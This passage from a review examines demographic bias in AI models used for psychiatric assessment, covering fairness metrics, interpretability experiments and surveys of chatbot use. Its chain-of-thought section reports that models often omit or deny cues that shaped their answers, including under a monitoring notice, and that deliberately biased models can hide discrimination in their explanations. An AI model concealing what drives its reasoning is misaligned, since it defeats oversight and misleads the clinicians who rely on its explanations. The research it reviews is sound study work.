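|---|---|---|
| True cases detected | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients flagged | 38 of 100 (38%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Flagged patients who have depression | 32 of 38 (84%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

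This model satisfies equalized odds, but a third of the men it flags are healthy, compared with about a sixth of the women. To make a positive result as reliable for men as for women while still detecting 16 cases among men, it would have to flag only 3 healthy men instead of 8, and its false-alarm rates for men and women would then no longer match. To flag men as often as women, it would have to flag 38 men, at least 18 of whom would be healthy.

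The choice depends on which error does more harm. Missed cases are probably the main worry with a depression screener that leads only to a conversation with a nurse. False alarms and the reliability of a positive result matter more with a diagnosis as damaging as schizophrenia. Equal rates of flagging can mislead in either case. When Wong and colleagues reweighted their training data, the gap in flagging fell from 24 percentage points to 2. The models became much fairer by that measure, even though minority patients had in fact screened positive more often.

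In psychiatry, the true rates are also often disputed, as with schizophrenia, so an auditor cannot say how large a gap an accurate model should show.

### The same answer for different reasons

A model can give two patients the same diagnosis but base one on symptoms and the other partly on a stereotype. An audit of outcomes alone would miss this difference. The stereotype could still change the diagnosis of another patient whose symptoms are less clear.

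Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, looked for such differences in GPT-4.1. They took 2,000 American medical questions and wrote versions that called the patient "he", "she" or "they". They also made versions that each left out one important clinical fact, which brought the total to about 69,000. They compared the model's explanations using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A score near 1 means that the two texts have much the same meaning.

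The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on the pronouns compared, and the least similar 5% of pairs scored below about 0.73 to 0.75. The team read 200 pairs from around that cutoff for each comparison. In about 80% of them, the explanations stressed different facts or ordered the steps differently. The paper concludes that reasoning can shift even when the diagnosis stays the same.

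The evidence for this is weak. The paper does not report how similar two explanations are when the pronoun stays the same, so ordinary variation between runs could account for much of the difference. It also does not report how often the final answer changed. The answer changed in three of the four examples it prints, so they are poor illustrations of different reasoning behind the same answer.

In those three examples, the model also seems to have had different facts in the two versions. For a 70-year-old with breathlessness, one explanation cites calcified plaques on the X-ray and gives asbestos as the cause, while the other does not list plaques and gives past radiotherapy as the cause. For a child with a cough, one explanation relies on X-ray findings, while the other describes the X-ray as "not shown". For a child with low blood counts, only one explanation mentions a key test result.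 The researchers may have paired versions that left out different facts, in which case the missing fact would explain the new answer better than the pronoun does.

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, measured the reasons behind credit decisions more directly. They trained small neural networks on financial data, so their results concern neither health nor LLMs. They matched each person with someone from the other group who had similar finances and the same true outcome. They then calculated how much each piece of information, such as income or debt, contributed to the model's decision about each person, and compared the two patterns.

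On American mortgage data from 2024, the equalized-odds gap between White and non-White applicants was only 0.006. But for 50.7% of people, the model gave the same answer as it gave their match while relying on a different pattern of information. On census data about income, a standard method for making outcomes fairer reduced the gap between men and women from 0.124 to 0.048, but the share of people who got the same answer as their match through different reasoning rose from 67.8% to 93.4%. Popoola and Sheppard explain that such methods force only the answers to agree, not the reasoning.

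These shares probably overstate the bias. The matched people are real people who also differ in other ways, which accounts for some of the differences in reasoning. The researchers also tested artificial data in which the correct answer depended only on finances. An ordinary network made almost perfect predictions, yet 38.9% of people still counted as having the same answer for different reasons. The network may have used other information in the data that differed between groups, although finances alone were enough to predict the correct answer. The study is better evidence that equal outcomes and equal reasoning are separate properties than that half of mortgage applicants face hidden bias.

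### Useless models and misleading averages

A gap can also close because the model has stopped distinguishing between people. This happened in *FAIR_XAI*, where a classifier with a fairness penalty classified nobody as depressed.

The credit study contains a less obvious case. On a German dataset, training a network for consistent reasoning alone reduced the equalized-odds gap to exactly zero, which Popoola and Sheppard interpret as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes fair outcomes. The network's F1 score was 0.8235. In that dataset, 70% of applicants are good credit risks, so a model that approved everybody would find every good risk and be right 70% of the time. Its F1 would be

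2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235

and its gap would be zero. The published figures are therefore exactly what approving everyone would produce.

Averages can hide a gap too. Suppose there are 100 people with depression in each of four groups, and a model detects 90 of the Black women, 50 of the Black men, 50 of the White women and 90 of the White men. The detection rate is 70% for each race and 70% for each sex, so separate audits by race and by sex would find no gap, although the model misses half of the Black men and White women and only a tenth of the others. This is a practical concern, since McCalla and colleagues' models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients only among women, and less often in Black patients among men.

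The questionnaires may also work differently for such combined groups. NNPHI's *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* summarises a study of the PHQ-8 across combinations of age, gender, education and race. The questionnaire worked a little differently in about 24% of the comparisons, just under the usual limit of 25%. But an auditor who checks every combination will soon find groups with too few patients. The laboratory recordings in *FAIR_XAI* included only about three non-White participants, too few to divide by sex.

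### Prejudice that a label does not trigger

Many vignette experiments state the patient's race, but a real patient writing to a chatbot may not. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning race. The models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. When the researchers asked about Black people explicitly, the models' descriptions were much more favourable. Training on human preferences did not remove the prejudice against the dialect, and could widen the gap between the models' descriptions of Black people and their responses to the dialect.

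Those models are now old, and the tests did not involve illness. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a later set of tests, compares models' performance across several English dialects, but on general tasks. In psychiatry, a model might mistake unfamiliar grammar for disorganised speech, which clinicians treat as a symptom of psychosis. A vignette that identifies the patient as a "Black man" but describes the symptoms in standard English cannot test for this.

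An audit could also make a model look much less biased by using only ordinary questions or only physicians as raters. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical LLM from Google. Specialists in health equity found bias in 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions and 12.6% of its answers to questions designed to provoke bias, some of which contained a prejudiced assumption that the model should have challenged. On one mixed set of questions, physicians found bias in 7.8% of answers and the equity specialists in 22.0%.

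### The case for outcome audits

Outcome audits are still necessary, because a diagnosis, referral or score affects the patient whatever the reasoning behind it. They are also practical. Most of the vignette experiments required only sending text to a model and reading the reply, which a hospital can do even with a commercial model whose internal workings are secret.

Consistent reasoning does not guarantee fair results either, as Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge. The cost-prediction program, for example, would have underestimated Black patients' needs even if it had applied the same rule to everyone, because the rule predicted costs rather than needs.

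Process audits can also flag differences that are medically sensible. If depressed men more often show irritability, or some ethnic groups more often have physical symptoms, a good clinician will give those signs more weight in those patients. A model trained to reason identically about everybody might miss more cases in those groups. Telling this kind of adjustment from a stereotype requires evidence about how symptoms differ between groups.

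Explanations are also uncertain evidence. In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations produced after a decision can never certify that a model is fair. They cite work in which researchers deliberately built discriminatory models whose explanations showed no sign of discrimination. An LLM's written reasoning may also fail to describe what produced its answer, even if nobody intended to deceive.

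A clinic needs an outcome audit to learn whether a model treats groups of patients differently. It also needs a process audit to find the cause, which determines the remedy, and to anticipate failures in cases that the test did not include. Both audits depend on the accuracy of the answers used to score the model. Clinicians can check those answers by interviewing a sample of patients from each group, including patients recorded as healthy, without seeing the records or the model's output.

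## Evidence from inside the models

A model's own written reasoning is the easiest evidence to get about how it reached an answer. Many LLMs write out their steps before answering, which is called a chain of thought. *MEDEQUALQA* treated such explanations as a record of how GPT-4.1 reasoned, but experiments suggest that this record is unreliable. Researchers can also change a model's internal numbers and see how the answer changes, which is much better evidence that a patient's identity affected the answer.

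### What written reasoning leaves out

In an early demonstration in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers but never mentioned the position.

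Later models disclose such influences only some of the time. In a 2025 test that Barez and colleagues cite, the prompt contained a suggested answer, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing a hint that they had evidently used.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer, and leaving out the hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But an auditor looking for prejudice needs to know about the kind of influence that these models omit.

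In the most recent measurement, from August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*) asked 15 open models for opinions, for example on a county's vote about resettling refugees, and included a cue about the user's own views. The cue either stated or only implied those views, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a document that the model received from a tool, such as an email search. Among the answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

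All 15 models recorded the decision to follow a cue less often when the cue was implied or came from a tool. The gap between cues from a message and cues from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The researchers also calculated the share of all answers given with a cue in which a model followed the cue without recording the decision. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool on this measure by at most 7 points. The test may overstate how much the models concealed, because each question had only two sides and some answers would have matched the user's views by chance.

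These cues concerned a user's opinions, not a patient's identity. Still, a clinical model would often get a patient's race from a retrieved record, or from hints such as a name or a need for an interpreter, and the models disclosed least under those conditions. Barez and colleagues examined 35 medical papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and found that 14 supported their central claims by treating the chains of thought as explanations.

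### Copying an internal state

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. In each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, and the next layer uses those lists to calculate new ones. The numbers are the model's internal state. Activation patching tests what part of that state does:

1. Run a short text, such as "The patient is Male", and save the numbers for the word "Male" in one layer.
2. Run a second text, such as a request to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, and overwrite the numbers for one of its tokens in the same layer with the saved ones.
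3. Let the model finish, and compare the result with what it produces without the copy.
4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens to find where the copy makes a difference.

Nothing else changes between the two runs, so the copied numbers must have caused any systematic difference in the output.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied this method to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the family in which Thaler and colleagues traced gender bias. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, it made 94% of them women, compared with about 76% of real American patients. The researchers measured the effect of each copy with a rewrite score:

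rewrite score = [P("Male" after copying) − P("Male" before)] / [1 − P("Male" before)]

If copying raised the probability of "Male" from 6% to 53%, the score would be 0.47 / 0.94 = 0.5.

Gender was concentrated at the last token of the disease's name in layer 18, near the middle of the model, where the score was highest. Copying the "Male" numbers there had little effect at their normal strength, but doubling them made every invented patient male. Numbers taken from the word "prostate" also worked, and they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing. The model therefore evidently represents stated and implied gender in similar ways.

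Race was more spread out across the layers. Copying affected it in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, and changing several neighbouring layers together worked better than changing one.

### The effect on predicted depression

Ahsan and colleagues then tested a psychiatric judgement by asking OLMo whether patients were at risk of depression. They used 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, excluding any that mentioned depression. For the gender test, they first replaced words such as "she" with "patient". They copied the internal state for one identity or another into the model at double strength, and repeated the test with four wordings of the question. They also ran a simpler version that stated the patient's identity in the prompt.

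| Difference in patients judged at risk | Identity copied in | Identity stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 ± 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus White | 8.25 ± 5.8 points | 4.3 points |

This is direct evidence that a model's internal representation of identity can change a psychiatric assessment. The size of the effect is less certain. Copying the model's internal representation of race had about twice the effect of stating race, perhaps because the researchers doubled the strength of the copied state. The effect of stating race is probably a better guide to how a label in a real note would change an assessment, although it was measured with only one wording.

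The sex difference is in the same direction as in clinicians' diagnoses. The racial difference is in the opposite direction if clinicians tend to overlook depression in Black patients, but Ahsan and colleagues cite a study of older adults to support the view that Black adults are diagnosed more often. All the summaries were originally about women, so the racial result may not hold for men, especially since the racial gap in McCalla and colleagues' experiment went in opposite directions for men and women.

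### A feature for Black patients

Activation patching can show that an internal state matters without showing what else it represents. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, helps by converting each state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilding the original state from that list. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a medical procedure. Researchers call these entries features and name each one by reading the passages that activate it most. They can also raise a feature's value or set it to zero before the model continues.

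In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used this method on two small Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They ran discharge summaries of Black and White patients through the models, then trained a classifier to find the features that best predicted race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to terms such as "African-American". Only 4.3% of the summaries included the patient's race, yet this feature predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

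The feature also responded to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More worryingly, it responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. The researchers found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

The method used to choose the feature may make this overlap look more typical than it is. Because most summaries didn't mention race, a feature could predict it well only by responding to other differences between Black and White patients' notes. If cocaine appeared more often in Black patients' notes, a feature that combined cocaine with Black identity would predict race better than one for Black identity alone. The models clearly contain such a combined feature, but they may also represent Black people in ways that have no link to crime or drugs.

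Ahsan and Wallace next raised the feature artificially and asked whether each of 500 hospital patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The calculation was

new value = old value + α × (highest value of any feature)

where α sets the strength. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for White patients changed it by −1 and +9 points.

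These very large effects do not measure what happens when a note calls a patient Black. The researchers chose α on a separate set of 100 summaries to get a high share of "Yes" answers in fluent text, so they selected for a strong effect. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so raising it may have introduced the idea of violence directly, as well as changing the patient's race. The contrast with the White feature is more informative than the size of either change.

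The models' explanations revealed none of this. The prompt required each answer to begin with the patient's race, and after the change the smaller model always wrote that the patient was Black. Yet none of the reasoning from either model contained a word such as "Black", "African" or "racial". In one example, the model instead cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

### Removing the feature

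If a feature carries prejudice, setting it to zero might remove the prejudice. This helped when Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients.

| Share of invented patients who were Black | Unchanged | With an anti-bias instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B model | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B model | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B model | 99% | 84% | 73% |

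Removing race-related features from the models hardly reduced the effect of race in real notes. The researchers inserted the patient's race into hospital summaries, asked whether the patient was at risk of the same three conditions, and measured the effect on the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", which converts into odds ratios. Describing the patient as Black instead of White multiplied the odds of "Yes" by about 1.16 for cocaine abuse, 1.20 for gestational hypertension and 1.67 for fibroids. This time they removed every race-related feature they had found, seven in one model and nine in the other. The ratio for cocaine abuse, the only psychiatric condition of the three, did not change, and the other two fell only to about 1.16 and 1.58.

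A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It reduced the gap in four of five tests, including two on pain medication. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer "Yes" for White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks race is entangled with clinical concepts, so removing a few features leaves most of race's influence in place. If so, removing more features could also remove information the model needs for a correct diagnosis.

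### Evidence from hiring and mortgages

Internal edits have worked better in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, would interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for signs of race or gender. With an anti-bias instruction, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero in simple tests. The instructions failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

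To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average internal state for each of two groups, such as Black and White applicants. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and every internal state has a position along it. If the two averages were at positions 2 and 6, the edit would move every state to 4 and change nothing else about it. Applying the edit to every token in every layer kept all the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to the applicant's race was the name of a college. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

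Written reasoning did not reveal the bias here either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks may have got the better result because they edited every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace mostly removed features from one. The task could also explain the difference, because race has fewer legitimate links to the contents of a CV than to a medical history. Testing the hiring method on psychiatric notes would help separate these explanations.

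Equal outcomes do not rule out a hidden bias. In the preliminary paper *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. Approval rates were equal, but the model's internal states differed. Adding the average difference to the middle layers, at many times its normal size, reversed nearly all of the affected decisions. This worked mainly in one direction, and the direction was the opposite in another model, Qwen2.5.

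Such a strong push does not show that the model would discriminate in ordinary use. However, the researchers also made it consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 of its parameters. Although they did this deliberately, the result somewhat supports Bommasani and Liang's warning that dormant biases could resurface when a developer trains a model further.

### Clinical studies from 2026

Later work on clinical text also finds that identity is hard to isolate inside a model. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examined three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and found many individual neurons, the small units within a layer, that respond to race. Different neurons were linked to group names, countries, languages and surnames. One neuron associated with Black patients corresponded to words such as "racism" and "segregation", which could reflect knowledge of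 discrimination as easily as prejudice.

They then asked the models to guess patients' race from indirect hints in hospital notes, such as the language a patient spoke. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the neurons for explicit mentions of Asian people corrected about 80% of these errors. The model had only three options, so suppressing "Asian" left just "White" and "Black", which makes this result less impressive. Reversing the neurons for indirect hints worked less well. The study did not test diagnosis or treatment.

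In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed that patients had each of 16 conditions, including depression. They changed one word in the prompt to make the patient male or female. The answer about depression changed in 172 of 582 summaries (29.6%). The summary itself stayed the same, so the stated gender may sometimes have contradicted its pronouns. Some answers might also have changed after any small edit. The figure does not show whether the model found depression more often in men or in women.

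The correction tracks which answer the model favours from layer to layer. It reinforces that answer, pushes against it or leaves it alone, depending on whether the preference strengthens. The correction reduced the share of changed answers from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but only from 29.6% to 27.8% for depression, a difference of about ten patients.

Deleting identity from the notes is not a simple alternative, because models may still guess it from other details. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) removed the gendered wording from 958 French hospital notes and asked nine models to guess each patient's gender. Many of the models guessed even though they could answer "uncertain", linking manual workers with men and homemakers with women. The study tested outputs, not internal representations,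 but it suggests why a model could still represent gender when reading notes without any "he" or "she".

### The source of the bias and access to models

The patching and feature experiments show that a model's internal representation of identity causally affects its answers. They do not show how the model acquired that representation, or whether its effect is larger than the association in the training data. When Tripathy and Buckmann write that their models "amplify" racial information, they mean that the internal difference grows from one layer to the next. Soetan attributed ClinicalBERT's bias to amplification inside the model without examining its internal states.

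Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence using OLMo, because its training text is public. They could count how often that text links depression with Black women and with White women, then compare the result with the 4-point or 8-point gap that Ahsan and colleagues found. They would also have to check the later stages of training, because those stages reversed OLMo's gender bias about occupations. Without such a comparison, the depression result doesn't show whether the model amplified, reproduced or weakened the association in its training text.

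All of these methods require access to the model's internal numbers, and most also require changing them. Companies that offer a model only through an online service rarely allow either. Ahsan and colleagues used OLMo instead of GPT-4 for this reason, and Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in commercial models but edit only open ones.

The developers could run these tests, but they publish little even about written reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports comprehensive tests of whether that reasoning is faithful. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report such results systematically in its safety framework reports.

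But access is not the only obstacle. Gema and colleagues' test included open models with more than a trillion parameters, whereas the clinical studies of internal states used models with 20 billion or fewer. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers, perhaps to protect patients' privacy, already has the access needed to audit the model's internal states.

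## From model output to patient care

A model that favours one group in every test has no effect on patients if nobody acts on its answers. But a biased model can do more harm than a prejudiced clinician if it advises far more people, or if its output enters the records that later clinicians and models learn from. Experiments have measured how advice changes decisions, and surveys show who uses chatbots, but the effect through records is still a hypothesis.

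### When people follow biased advice

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

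One group of participants decided without advice. The others saw advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for African American and Muslim men. The researchers created this bias deliberately by training GPT-2 on 2,000 short example sentences. Some of these participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag that the call carried a risk of violence, or no flag if the model favoured medical help.

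The table shows the odds of calling the police for African American men relative to Caucasian men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
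| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African American men. Clinical experience did not obviously protect against this effect. Participants had shown no clear prejudice when they decided without advice, so the biased instructions created a gap more than they amplified one.

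The clinicians may still have been biased. The confidence interval for their unaided decisions about African American men runs from 0.60 to 1.17, so a small bias in either direction is possible. The summaries also stated race and religion explicitly, for example by explaining that a man had not drunk alcohol because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, accent or photograph might have provoked more prejudice.

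The wording of the advice strongly affected whether people followed it. When the biased model told clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. A flag from the same model had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87). Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own unbiased judgement. The evidence for this is stronger for religion than for race. Clinicians' racial gap was 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that this difference could easily be chance.

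Good advice also has less influence when it is given as a flag. The unbiased model's instructions multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while its flags multiplied them by only 1.57. Among non-experts, the figures were 2.87 for instructions and 1.18 for flags, and the effect of flags was not statistically significant. A hospital that switches from instructions to flags would therefore lose some of the benefit of an accurate model.

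Clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones, perhaps because the biased model suggested calling the police unreasonably often. If so, they noticed that there were too many flags, but not necessarily that the model was prejudiced. A model that raised a normal number of flags but flagged the wrong people might be harder for them to resist.

GPT-2's age matters less than it would in a test of accuracy, because participants saw only a line of advice and the experiment measured their response to it. But current chatbots usually also give reasons, which could expose a stereotype or make it more convincing. Adam and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people worse at spotting a model's mistakes. The reasons may also omit the influence of race or gender, as in the hiring tests.

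Bad advice can also affect treatment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) cites an experiment in which incorrect AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants than they were without AI. The experiment looked at errors in general, not errors about a particular group.

The same readiness to follow advice would help patients if the model were less biased than the clinician, or more accurate, as most of the models in the trauma study were. Adam and colleagues' experiment shows that a strong, artificial bias can pass from a model to clinicians, but it does not show how much of a real model's bias would. A trial closer to practice would give clinicians advice from an LLM in current use and compare the gap in their decisions with and without that advice.

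### Who asks chatbots about mental health

Many people consult a chatbot without any clinician to check the answer. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16%, or more than 40 million people, had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. Some of this use comes close to assessment. Of all adults, 11% had used it to look up symptoms or general information about a mental-health condition, and 7% had asked it for help deciding whether to seek professional care. Only 42% of those who used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental-health professional, whereas 58% of those who used it for physical health followed up with a doctor.

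Use differs by race. The table combines KFF's figures with those from *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The last row divides Pew's figure for emotional support by its figure for any chatbot use.

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for mental-health advice in the past year (KFF) | 12% | 19% | 21% | – |
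| Ever use chatbots for anything (Pew) | 46% | 49% | 49% | 70% |
| Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice (Pew) | 7% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| Emotional support as a share of chatbot users | 15% | 27% | 31% | 24% |

Black and White adults are about equally likely to use chatbots, but Black adults are about twice as likely to use them for emotional support. Asian adults' high rate of use for emotional support partly reflects their greater use of chatbots overall. KFF found no racial difference in the use of AI for physical health, so the difference is specific to mental health.

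Two other surveys from 2026 found the same pattern after adjusting for other characteristics. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, the odds of using AI for mental-health concerns in a typical week were 2.09 times as high for Black adults as for White adults, and 1.71 times as high for people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety as for others. Weekly use was reported by 35.3% of respondents, more than twice the share that KFF found for a whole year, so the samples or questions must have differed considerably. The racial comparison is more trustworthy than the total because it appears in every survey.

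*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that the odds of asking a chatbot for mental-health advice at least monthly were 5.45 times as high for Black respondents as for White ones. The confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66, so the survey supports a difference but can't show whether it is modest or very large.

Poor access to care is a likely reason. In KFF's survey, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental-health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among people on low incomes who used AI for any kind of health advice, 32% cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Race, age and insurance overlap, so these figures do not separate their effects. In a December news report, *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts*, Gore (2026) also attributes Black Americans' use to gaps in access, and adds that they fear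 racial bias in the technology.

Confidence in chatbots does not seem to explain the difference. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with depression. According to *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, only 16% of Black adults thought they help more, while 25% thought they hurt more and 40% were unsure. White adults were more negative, with 14% saying chatbots help more and 39% saying they hurt more.

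That survey found that 34% of adults use chatbots for health in general (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*), but it did not measure how many use them for mental health. A quarter of adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Upper-income adults and college graduates were more likely than others to use them for health, so the link with poor access does not hold for every kind of medical question.

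A group that uses a chatbot more can suffer more harm from it, even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. Suppose it gives a misleading answer to 10% of the people who ask about their mental health. At KFF's rates of use, it would mislead 2.1% of all Black adults and 1.2% of all White adults. If it misled 15% of Black users and 10% of White users, the figures would be about 3.2% and 1.2%. An error rate 1.5 times as high for Black users would therefore make the share of Black adults misled about 2.6 times the share of White adults.

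Good answers would also reach a larger share of Black adults, and for someone with no access to a clinician, the alternative to a biased chatbot may be no assessment. The surveys do not cover what these users would otherwise have done or what happened to them afterwards, both of which are needed to judge the effect on care. They also do not show how often users mention their race, and a chatbot may respond differently to someone's dialect than to a stated race.

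The American figures do not apply everywhere. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary-school students surveyed in England used chatbots for mental-health support, and nearly all of those also sought help elsewhere. The American polls surveyed adults.

### How rarely researchers check for bias

Researchers are also building specialised systems that detect mental illness from what people write. In August 2026, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues published *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 studies of such systems from 2019 to 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the studies were about detecting depressive disorders, and two-thirds used posts from social media or online forums. Only ten used electronic health records.

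Most of the papers (164) mentioned an issue related to bias or clinical usefulness, but a mention can be as little as one sentence acknowledging a limitation. The most common subject was data collection, including the technical problem of having too few examples of a disorder. Only 31 discussed issues that arise after a system goes into use, such as whether it works in other clinics or how it affects patients.

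The papers often left out basic information about the people in their data. Of the 201 papers, 122 did not give the number of participants, only 32 reported sex or gender, and only 11 reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. One cause is the choice of data, since people who post anonymously on Reddit rarely give demographic details.

The labels in these datasets can reproduce disparities in human diagnosis. One popular collection, from the eRisk research competitions, initially contained 137 Reddit users labelled as depressed and 755 controls. Users were labelled as depressed only if they clearly stated that they had been diagnosed. The controls included some people who posted in a forum about depression but didn't mention a diagnosis. If doctors overlook depression more often in some groups, depressed people from those groups will more often be labelled as controls.

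The review excluded studies that used only invented text, which left out most of the vignette experiments on commercial models. It also ends in 2024, and many of the systems it covers use BERT and similar older models. It is therefore better evidence about research practice than about the tools that clinics now buy. Only 64 of the papers mentioned using a standard psychiatric tool or classification to decide who was ill, so high scores in many of the others are little evidence of clinical benefit.

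### How prejudice could return to the records

An LLM drafting a psychiatric note might describe a Black patient as "guarded" where it would have described a White patient as "anxious". If the clinician signs the note, the next clinician will read "guarded" as a colleague's observation. A developer might later use the note to train a new model, and the training data would not show that the word came from an older model.

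Evidence exists for parts of this chain. Rickman found that Gemma's summaries of the same care notes differed by gender, and experiments reviewed in *Words Matter* found that stigmatising notes lower clinicians' opinions of a patient. But these are separate studies of separate steps. Whether prejudice grows as it goes around the whole loop remains a hypothesis, and simple arithmetic shows what it depends on:

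next gap in the records = s × a × current gap + (1 − s) × c

Here *s* is the share of new diagnoses that follow a model trained on current records, *a* is the factor by which the model multiplies the gap in those records, and *c* is the gap in clinicians' own diagnoses.

Suppose that clinicians' own gap is 10 percentage points, the records start with the same gap, and half of new diagnoses follow the model (*s* = 0.5). If the model multiplies the gap by 1.5 (*a* = 1.5), the gap in the records grows to 12.5 points, then 14.4, and levels off at 20. If the model only reproduces the gap, it stays at 10. If the model shrinks the gap to 0.8 of its size, the records settle at about 8.3. The gap in the records therefore grows only if the model amplifies it. It keeps growing until it reaches 100 points only if *s* × *a* is 1 or more.

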